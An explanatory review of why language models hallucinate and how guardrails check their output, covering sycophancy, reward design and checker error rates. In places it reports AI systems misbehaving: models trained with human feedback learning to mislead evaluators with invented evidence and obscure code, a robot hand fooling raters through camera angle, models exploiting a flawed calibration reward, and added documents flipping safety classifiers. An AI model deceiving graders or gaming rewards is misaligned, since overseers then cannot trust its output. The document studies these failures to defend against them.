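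OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update anyway. It had used user approval both as a training reward and as a reason to release the update, so a bias in that approval could go unnoticed at both steps. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch.

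### Wrong answers that convince people

People can also reward a wrong answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such answers harder to catch. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They paid 35 freelancers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

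Training with human feedback barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. In question answering, the freelance evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. When the reward model was trained on judgements of the same kind of task, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests despite being partly wrong.

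A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on how far these numbers apply to ordinary training. They found that the original code cut the stories off so early that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have found the answer, and that the reward model saw none of the story. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%.

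The critics reran only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators. But the flaw they found is serious. It left the reward model, like raters who haven't seen the refund policy, able to judge how an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The original experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often normal training misleads people, but it still shows that a model with no way of learning to be right can learn to be persuasive. The critics accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

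### Over-optimizing a reward model

The reward model in the refund example has so far predicted the raters' choices perfectly, but a real one can give very inaccurate scores to unfamiliar answers. Over-optimization means training a language model so heavily on the reward model's scores that the scores keep rising while the actual quality of the answers falls.

Go back to the informed raters, who gave the correct refusal a reward of 1.39 and the false promise 0. Suppose that once in a thousand runs the model also invents an official-sounding "60-day goodwill extension". No rater has ever seen such a reply, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 3. If the model starts with 70% correct refusals, the formula for the trained model gives:

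| λ | Average reward | Correct refusal | Invented extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.97 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 94% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 2.71 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Stronger training makes the model more accurate up to a point. Beyond that point the invented extension dominates and accuracy falls, but a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that a few rare answers with extreme rewards can reverse the effect of training in this way. Wen and colleagues cite a real case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the answers became longer and worse.

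Besides keeping λ high, a developer can collect new comparisons during training so that raters see the invented extension and mark it down. This works only if the raters recognize that the extension is invented.

### Lost calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose accuracy is 60% has an error of 0.30.

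Rewarding only correct answers can destroy a model's calibration. Suppose a model faces many questions on which its most probable answer has a 70% chance of being right. It gets the most reward by giving that answer every time, so training pushes the answer's probability towards 100%, even though the model is still right only 70% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with stated confidence. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the calibration error after training was 0.37. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, at 53.9%, but the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. An equally accurate model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would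 have the same calibration errors after training. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Giving a model source documents doesn't by itself stop it from being confident in wrong answers. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that look up documents before answering, reports a calibration error of 0.318 and many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8.

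Some critics doubt that feedback training can ever fix this. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models can't introspect, so a phrase like "I'm not sure" reflects what usually appears in that context rather than the model's real uncertainty. They also note that a reward model is meant to reduce the need for human judgement, which gives people fewer chances to notice a false statement. The second point is sound, but a model may not need deep introspection to become calibrated. It could learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, much as a weather forecaster learns from past forecasts.

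### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The same concern applies to models that write out their reasoning, because they usually learn from right-or-wrong rewards. Hu, Gu and colleagues surveyed studies with conflicting results, but they see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably make it more accurate on facts.

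An experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) suggests one reason for the conflicting results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". On four sets of factual questions, the trained model almost never abstained. The share of questions it answered wrongly rose from 53% to 63% without documents to consult, but fell from 54% to 48% with them. Accuracy improved in both cases, but wrong answers became less common only where the gain in accuracy was larger than the drop in abstention.

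### Training that rewards abstention

If the reward causes the guessing, a different reward should reduce it. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group has one abstention and one wrong answer, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest and training favors abstaining less.

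The table shows the Llama model's averages over the four question sets. Coverage is the sum of right and wrong answers, and the last column is the share of delivered answers that were wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Wrong answers as a share of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 32 | 53 | 85 | 62% |
| RLHF, no documents | 21 | 58 | 79 | 74% |
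| TruthRL, no documents | 31 | 21 | 52 | 40% |
| Original model, with documents | 38 | 54 | 92 | 59% |
| RLHF, with documents | 43 | 50 | 93 | 54% |
| TruthRL, with documents | 44 | 19 | 63 | 30% |

Compared with the original model, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than 60% and lost almost no right ones. The fairer comparison is with the right-or-wrong reward, which produced 52 right answers with documents. TruthRL produced 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. But it leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered, even with documents. It also still guesses too much on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where it got 8% right and 16% wrong without documents. If each mistake lost a point, a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

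Damani and colleagues took another route, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Their model always answers but also states its confidence *q*, a number between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts a penalty, known as the Brier score, for the distance between the confidence and the outcome:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

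If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.36 by claiming 60% confidence and only 0.27 by claiming 90%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

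On the questions it trained on, RLCR was about as accurate as the right-or-wrong reward (62.1% against 63.0%) and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the unfamiliar questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a clear improvement. A shop that relied on the stated confidence would still often be misled. RLCR doesn't lower coverage by itself, but the shop loses coverage when it withholds answers below a confidence level it chooses.

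The exact formula matters because replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest guess. If a right answer earns 1 + log *q* and a wrong one earns log(1 − *q*), an honest 50% guess earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that two small models exploited flaws of this kind. The scoring counted abstention as a wrong answer, so the models abstained as an easy way to be wrong with low confidence.

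TruthRL uses one fixed penalty for wrong answers during training, although a medical service and a pub quiz need different ones. Researchers had tried to train a single model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt, with a higher penalty for a higher target, but it behaved the same whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose half of a group abstains and half answers wrongly. The rewards lie 0.5 above and below the average with a penalty of 1, and 4.5 above and below it with a penalty of 9. The division turns these differences into +1 and −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty no longer affects training.

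He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%. The model's behavior now changes with the user's target, but a user who asks for 90% accuracy doesn't get it, and receives no answer to about half of the questions.

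### What better practice can and can't solve

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. The paper acknowledges that the line between the two is blurred.

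They class biased, hurried or badly informed raters as a tractable problem. In one experiment they cite, raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because from that angle it seemed to have a grip. A second camera angle might have shown raters that it didn't, just as a copy of the refund policy would help the raters in the refund example.

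Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work poorly, even with full information and plenty of time. They cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Another fundamental problem, in their view, is that people can be misled, since the reward depends on what raters approve of and not on what is true. Careful checking also costs more per answer, so a fixed budget buys fewer comparisons.

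TruthRL and RLCR avoid these limits because they reward agreement with an answer key instead of a rater's approval, so neither is RLHF in the sense Casper and colleagues use. But both methods can train only on questions with known answers. A shop can write such questions about its refund policy, but there is no answer key for advice on a career change or a difficult letter, so the reward there still depends on someone's judgement.

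## How guardrails check what goes in and what comes out

Even a carefully trained model will sometimes wrongly promise a refund, so a shop may add guardrails. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a comparison of two dates, and always give the same result for the same input. Others are checkers, which are trained models that can handle ordinary prose but make mistakes of their own.

### One request from start to finish

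Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether they can still get a refund on a kettle they bought 40 days ago. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes how NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source toolkit, handles such a message. An input check can accept the message, alter it (for instance, to remove a card number) or reject it. The system then searches the shop's documents and adds the refund policy to the prompt, and a second check can filter out irrelevant passages. Dialogue rules determine what kind of step comes next. If that step needs a tool, such as an order lookup, another check inspects the request and its result. The model then drafts a reply, which an output check can accept, alter or reject. The shop can leave out any of these checks. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common.

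When a draft answer fails a check, the simplest response is to block it and send a standard message. The system can also rewrite the faulty sentence or try again. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Guardrails AI, another toolkit, automatically writes a corrective prompt, sends it to the model and checks the new answer too. As a last resort, the system usually refers the question to an employee. *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025) describes a supervising program that passes a question to a person, another model or a more restricted procedure when confidence falls below a set threshold.

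Retrying increases coverage but doesn't by itself make the delivered answers more reliable. Suppose the model promises the refund in three runs out of ten, and the output check catches 80% of these promises and never stops a correct refusal. Without retries, 70% of customers get the correct refusal, 6% get the false promise and 24% go to an employee. With up to two retries, these figures become 90.8%, 7.8% and 1.4%. About 7.9% of the delivered answers are wrong in both cases, because every new draft is another chance for a false promise to pass the check. Telling the model what was wrong with its draft may lower that share.

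### Allowed topics and dialogue paths

A developer who uses NeMo Guardrails lists the kinds of message to expect from customers, with examples, and writes a "flow" that sets what happens after each. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software applies these flows. It turns a customer's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the stored examples with the most similar numbers. The software gives these examples to a language model, which writes a short label for the message, such as "ask about refund". If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step; otherwise, the model chooses one. The model then writes a reply that fits that step.

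A message with a matching label always leads to the step the developer chose. A refund question might lead to an order lookup, and a question about politics to a polite refusal. This depends on the model choosing the right label. Even then, the flow fixes only the kind of reply, so the model can still say something false about a permitted topic. For sensitive cases, a developer can replace the model's wording with fixed text. The three steps run one after another, so in the 2023 version a guarded reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an unguarded one.

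### Formats enforced during generation

To look up an order, the shop's software needs the order number in a predictable place. Developers therefore often ask for the output as JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and write a schema that lists the fields and the values each may hold. They can enforce the schema while the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out the set *A* of tokens that could continue a valid record. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

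$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in A \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model won't omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list. The exceptions are safety refusals and answers cut off by the length limit.

The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, and enforcing it can prevent a sensible answer. Suppose the field "refund allowed" accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model assigns 30% probability to "no", 20% to "yes" and 50% to words that would begin a request for the purchase date. Enforcing the schema removes the request and rescales "no" to 60% and "yes" to 40%. The model cannot abstain in that field unless the schema includes a value such as "unknown".

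*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. It also improved some of the content, because two models had been writing prices as text where the schema required a number. Other errors remained. One task called for a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, which was valid because the schema required only one request. Another model requested both but filled the email body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

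Enforcing a format can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every record was valid whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or software enforced it, but enforcement reduced the share of correct records from 91.5% to 48%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted. Ray recommends letting the model work out its answer freely and putting it into the format afterwards. However, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement did not affect correctness for Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid output.

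### The refund rule and its weak point

Once the purchase date is in a field, a program can make the refund decision without a language model. Suppose the customer bought the kettle on 26 October and writes on 5 December. The program subtracts one date from the other, gets 40 days, and refuses the refund because that exceeds the 30-day limit. The decision is always right if the date is right and the rule matches the policy.

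The weak point is where the model translates free text into the field. The customer may write, "I ordered the kettle in late October and it came on 10 November." If the model enters 10 November as the purchase date, the program computes 25 days and approves the refund. The record is valid and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because 10 November is the delivery date.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 models, including one from the researchers' own company, fill in fields. Each model received a source text, a question and a schema. The outputs nearly always fitted the schema, but even the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right from ordinary text, and the best result on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", and the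 researchers switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore probably understate how often a leading model would find a single purchase date. Long forms are harder to fill in. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses PDF documents, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

A shop can avoid much of this risk by taking the date from its own records. OpenAI's guide suggests giving a model functions that query a database, for example to help customers with their orders. The model supplies an order number, and the software returns the stored date. The returned date is correct if the record is correct and the model supplied the right order number. An order number is also easier to check than a date in a sentence, because the software can confirm that it exists and belongs to the logged-in customer.

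In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested a system at IBM in which a language model extracted the facts from a question and a logic program applied the written policy to them. In most cases this worked better than putting the policy in the prompt, and it used about a tenth as many tokens.

### Company policy translated into logic

A programmer can write one refund rule by hand, but an insurer may have hundreds of pages of policy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks that uses language models to translate such documents into formal logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. Before the chatbot goes into service, a model turns the policy into variables and rules, which staff can inspect, test and correct. The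 shop's rule would be:

$$\text{daysSincePurchase} > 30 \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{refundAllowed}$$

When the chatbot has drafted an answer, three language models separately translate the conversation into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. For the false promise, *P* is "daysSincePurchase = 40" and *C* is "refundAllowed". A solver, which is a program that works out what follows logically from a set of statements, then tests them against the policy's rules *M*. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and the three main verdicts are:

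| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* ⊨ *C* |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* ⊨ not *C* |
| Satisfiable | neither *C* nor its opposite follows |

The false promise is invalid, and the correct refusal is valid. For an item bought 20 days ago, a promise of a refund would be satisfiable but not valid, because the rule above covers when the shop refuses a refund but not when it grants one. Somebody has to notice this gap and add a rule for when the shop grants refunds.

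According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the verdict follows from the rules with mathematical certainty if the translation is right, but the translation comes from language models and may contain errors. By default, the system reports the text as ambiguous unless all three translations agree. A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables capture. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a claim that a student may submit work late might pass even though the doctor's note is fake, because no variable records whether a note is genuine. The checks return verdicts with explanations but don't block anything, so the shop's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

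An and colleagues tested the system on 563 pairs of questions and answers, three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. A third of the answers were wrong or incomplete. At the strictest setting, the system approved only 10 of the 558 bad answers, but it also approved only 169 of the 1,131 good ones, or 14.9%. The researchers emphasize a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A guardrail that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. For a business that sends out only approved answers, it matters more that 10 of the 179 approvals, or 5.6%, were mistakes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but only 42.4% of all verdicts in this test were right.

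An and colleagues reply that the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. On real companies' policies, three rounds of revision with the system's feedback raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, though the same system judged which answers were valid.

Human corrections to the translated policy help too. The first translation of Ryanair's refund policy denied refunds to all passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, missing the exception for those the airline refused to let board. Several hours of correcting such errors by hand raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. However, the test contained only 18 bad answers, so a guardrail that wrongly approves 15% of bad answers could plausibly have made no mistakes. The staff had also seen some of the test questions while making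 their corrections.

Software can help find policy requirements that are missing from a guardrail's rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that numbers the requirements in a policy and links each one to at least one rule. It then compares the rules' decisions with those of a language model that reads the original policy. Agreement shows that the rules match the model's reading of the policy, which may differ from what the company meant.

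### Grounding checks and consistency checks

Many answers don't come down to a rule. If a customer asks how to descale the kettle, the manual explains it in prose, and a checker has to judge whether the reply agrees with the manual. The simplest grounding check has a language model judge the whole answer at once. NeMo Guardrails offered one of this kind in 2023. But a long answer can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, so many later checks test each claim separately:

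1. Split the draft into claims that are each true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the source that are most likely to bear on it.
3. Have the checker judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.
4. If the source supports every claim, send the draft.
5. Otherwise delete or rewrite the failed claims and return to step 1.
6. After a set number of failures, withhold the answer or pass the question to an employee.

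Suppose the draft reads: "That's still fine, and the money will arrive within five days." Step 1 has to replace "that" with "a refund after 40 days", or the checker can't test the first claim. The policy contradicts that claim. It doesn't cover how quickly the shop pays, so the second claim fails as well, even if it is true. At best, a grounding check guarantees that an answer agrees with its source, so if the shop has shortened its refund period to 14 days but not updated the document, a promise that the shop no longer makes will pass the check.

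Rebedea and colleagues tested the NeMo version on equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. With two OpenAI models of the time as checkers, it classified about 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A consistency check has the model answer the same question several times and tests whether the answers agree, so it needs no source. It assumes that invented details vary from run to run. In NeMo Guardrails, a language model compares one answer with all the others. Such a check would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

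In the refund example, suppose the shop sends a draft only if two further runs agree with it. When the model is right in seven runs out of ten, all three answers are correct 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. The shop then answers only 37% of customers automatically, but the share of those answers that are wrong falls from 30% to 7%. If the model instead misreads the policy in seven runs out of ten, 93% of the answers the shop sends after the same check are wrong.

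Rebedea and colleagues tested their consistency check on 20 questions with a false premise, where the right response is to point out the false premise or decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo responded correctly to 65% by itself and 95% with the check. But the test included no answerable questions, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

An and colleagues' experiment gives a fuller comparison because it includes good answers. On the same pairs as Amazon's system, they ran MiniCheck, which checks claims against a source, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between answers. They also asked a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge each answer against the policy. The last column is calculated from their counts.

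| | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Bad answers as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.4% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 17.0% |

The logic-based system lets the fewest bad answers through, but its lead over an ordinary language model is modest given that it approves fewer than half as many good answers. It also shows which rule led to each verdict, so staff can check the reasoning. The ranking might change with real errors, because the researchers made most of the bad answers mechanically, for instance by turning a "yes" into a "no".

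### A system that combines rules and checkers

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Bamberg for an expert witness who writes reports on damaged medical devices. A language model with 8 billion parameters drafts the chapters. It runs on a local computer because the expert's duty of confidentiality forbids sending case files elsewhere.

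Before the model writes anything, a fixed rule checks that the case file contains enough facts. For an account of the damage, the file must include either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the model doesn't run.

After the model writes a chapter, the software extracts dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the case file. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but it flags the identifier BF-1HTJO if the file has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. Free-text statements have no exact match, so the software scores their similarity to the source in five ways and combines the scores. It runs each comparison in both directions to find invented content in the draft and facts missing from it.

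The researchers planted errors in the texts and ran each component 100 times:

| Component | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before generation | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

The rule before generation is the easiest to apply, since it looks for required facts in a structured file. Exact comparison misses 17% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers because the software has to find them in the prose using patterns that the developers wrote, and it can't compare an item that matches no pattern. The refund rule has the same weakness. Similarity scores can fail because a false statement can closely resemble a true one. For example, "The pump failed before the fall" and "the pump failed after the fall" differ by one word, which could decide who pays.

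The detection rates don't show how often the checks flagged correct text, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than a model's own. In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Total time was 30% lower with the system, mainly because drafting took half as long, but the final review took twice as long.

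## How often guardrails miss errors or block good answers

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of wrong answers it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. Anyone evaluating a guardrail needs to know both, because it would have a miss rate of zero if it flagged every answer and a false alarm rate of zero if it flagged none.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. If the checker misses 20% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the 9,500 good ones, it catches 400 wrong answers and flags 950 good ones.

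| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Delivered | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

Of the answers customers receive, 1.2% are wrong, compared with 5% of the drafts. But only 30% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the shop withholds all of them, it blocks more than two good answers for every wrong one and delivers only 86.5% of its answers.

For any share of wrong drafts *w*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

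$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{w(1-m)}{w(1-m)+(1-w)f}$$

$$\text{share of delivered answers that are wrong} = \frac{wm}{wm+(1-w)(1-f)}$$

The first formula is an old one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) uses it to warn that a checker's two error rates may carry over from one setting to another, but the share of its flags that are right does not. With the same checker, the shop would get these results:

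| Drafts that are wrong | Flags that are right | Delivered answers that are wrong | Flags per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.9% | 69% | 5.9% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 126 |

The top row comes from a real chatbot at a Korean financial company. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports that human assessors found errors of various kinds in 960 of the chatbot's 2,265 answers. Experts inspected 434 of those 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests that about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers still hallucinated at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing a supplied text.

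If the shop switches to a better model and the share of wrong drafts falls from 5% to 1%, the checker still flags about as many good answers as before, but there are far fewer errors to catch. An employee reviewing the flags now reads 13 flagged answers to find one mistake. That may be worthwhile if the mistake is a promise to refund a kettle, but probably not if it's a slightly wrong delivery estimate. For half of the flags to be right at this lower error rate, the shop would need a checker with a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. Hobbs and Hinson add that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the checker, so even the errors it catches may reach customers.

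### False alarms about citations

The company GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found made-up citations in 53 of them. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automatic reference checker on its submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well such checkers work by testing 13 of them on 1,119 real and false references. The false ones ranged from invented papers to real papers with the wrong authors. One checker only looked up each paper's digital identifier (DOI), and the other 12 were language models working from memory.

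The last column below assumes that 2% of citations are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False citations caught | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 3% |

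Even the best of these checkers is wrong about five out of every six times it flags a citation. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches almost as many false citations as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a conference using it would have to review nearly four times as many flags for each error found. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend having a person check each flag, since most flags are false accusations against a named author.

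Even with up to five database lookups per citation, GPT-5.1 flagged 48% of the real citations, while catching 97% of the false ones. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers. A shop's grounding check would make the same mistake if it rejected every claim that the first document it found didn't mention. Kim and colleagues caught 99% of the false citations and flagged only 3.7% of the real ones by having a rule-based program settle the clear cases and pass the rest to a model with lookups. However, they had developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they regard these results as an upper limit.

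### How good the best checkers are

LLM-AggreFact is a widely used benchmark for grounding checks. It has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and people have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

In November 2026 the best published average was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson reached it with their own company's system, which queries three models and combines their answers. A single model, nimble-v4-max, scored within a tenth of a point of that. Two of the three models in the system are commercial products, and when used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, the shop's checker would let through 165 of its 500 wrong answers. About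 1.9% of the delivered answers would be wrong, and 24% of the flags would be correct. The checker in the worked example is therefore slightly better than these two products.

Scores also vary widely with the kind of text. The top systems score about 90% on one collection, REVEAL, but only about 60% on another, ExpertQA. A shop therefore can't use the average to predict how well a system will do on its own manuals and customer questions.

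Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it. Compared with the strictest of its three models alone, the system wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones, and the two had about the same balanced accuracy. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports a larger trade-off on real reviews of scientific papers. A model trained for the task caught all 20 hallucinations but falsely flagged 22.1% of the rest, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and falsely flagged 0.3%. If 5% of the material were hallucinated, about 19% of the trained model's flags would be correct, compared with 94% of Claude's. Because the test had only 20 hallucinations, the trained model's true miss rate could still be over 10%.

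Many tests of checkers use errors planted by researchers, which are easier to catch than those models make unprompted. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector and scored it by F1, which is high only if the detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. It scored 99.6% on hallucinations a model had produced on request, but only 66–69% on two sets of hallucinations models had produced unprompted. Errors were rarer in the unprompted sets, which tends to lower F1, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap. Amazon's test of its logic-based guardrail and the Bamberg test of a system for expert reports relied largely on artificial errors, so both may understate how many real errors get through.

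The human labels have errors too. In *RT4CHART*, Yu and Zhang (2026) relabelled part of RAGTruth, one of the collections in LLM-AggreFact, and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels showed. The benchmark would have counted a correct flag on one of the overlooked hallucinations as a false alarm, so some checkers may be better than their scores suggest.

### When extra documents change the verdict

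A developer may test a guardrail on questions alone and then use it in a system that adds retrieved documents to every prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added documents affect guardrails that judge whether a request or a reply is harmful. Five such models were given 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages didn't change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

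Adding the passages changed a checker's verdict on a request in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong, meaning that the checker accepted a harmful request it had caught without the passages. The checkers also judged more than 54,000 replies with and without the passages. Their verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases, and in a sample of 150 changes that people reviewed, 64% were from right to wrong.

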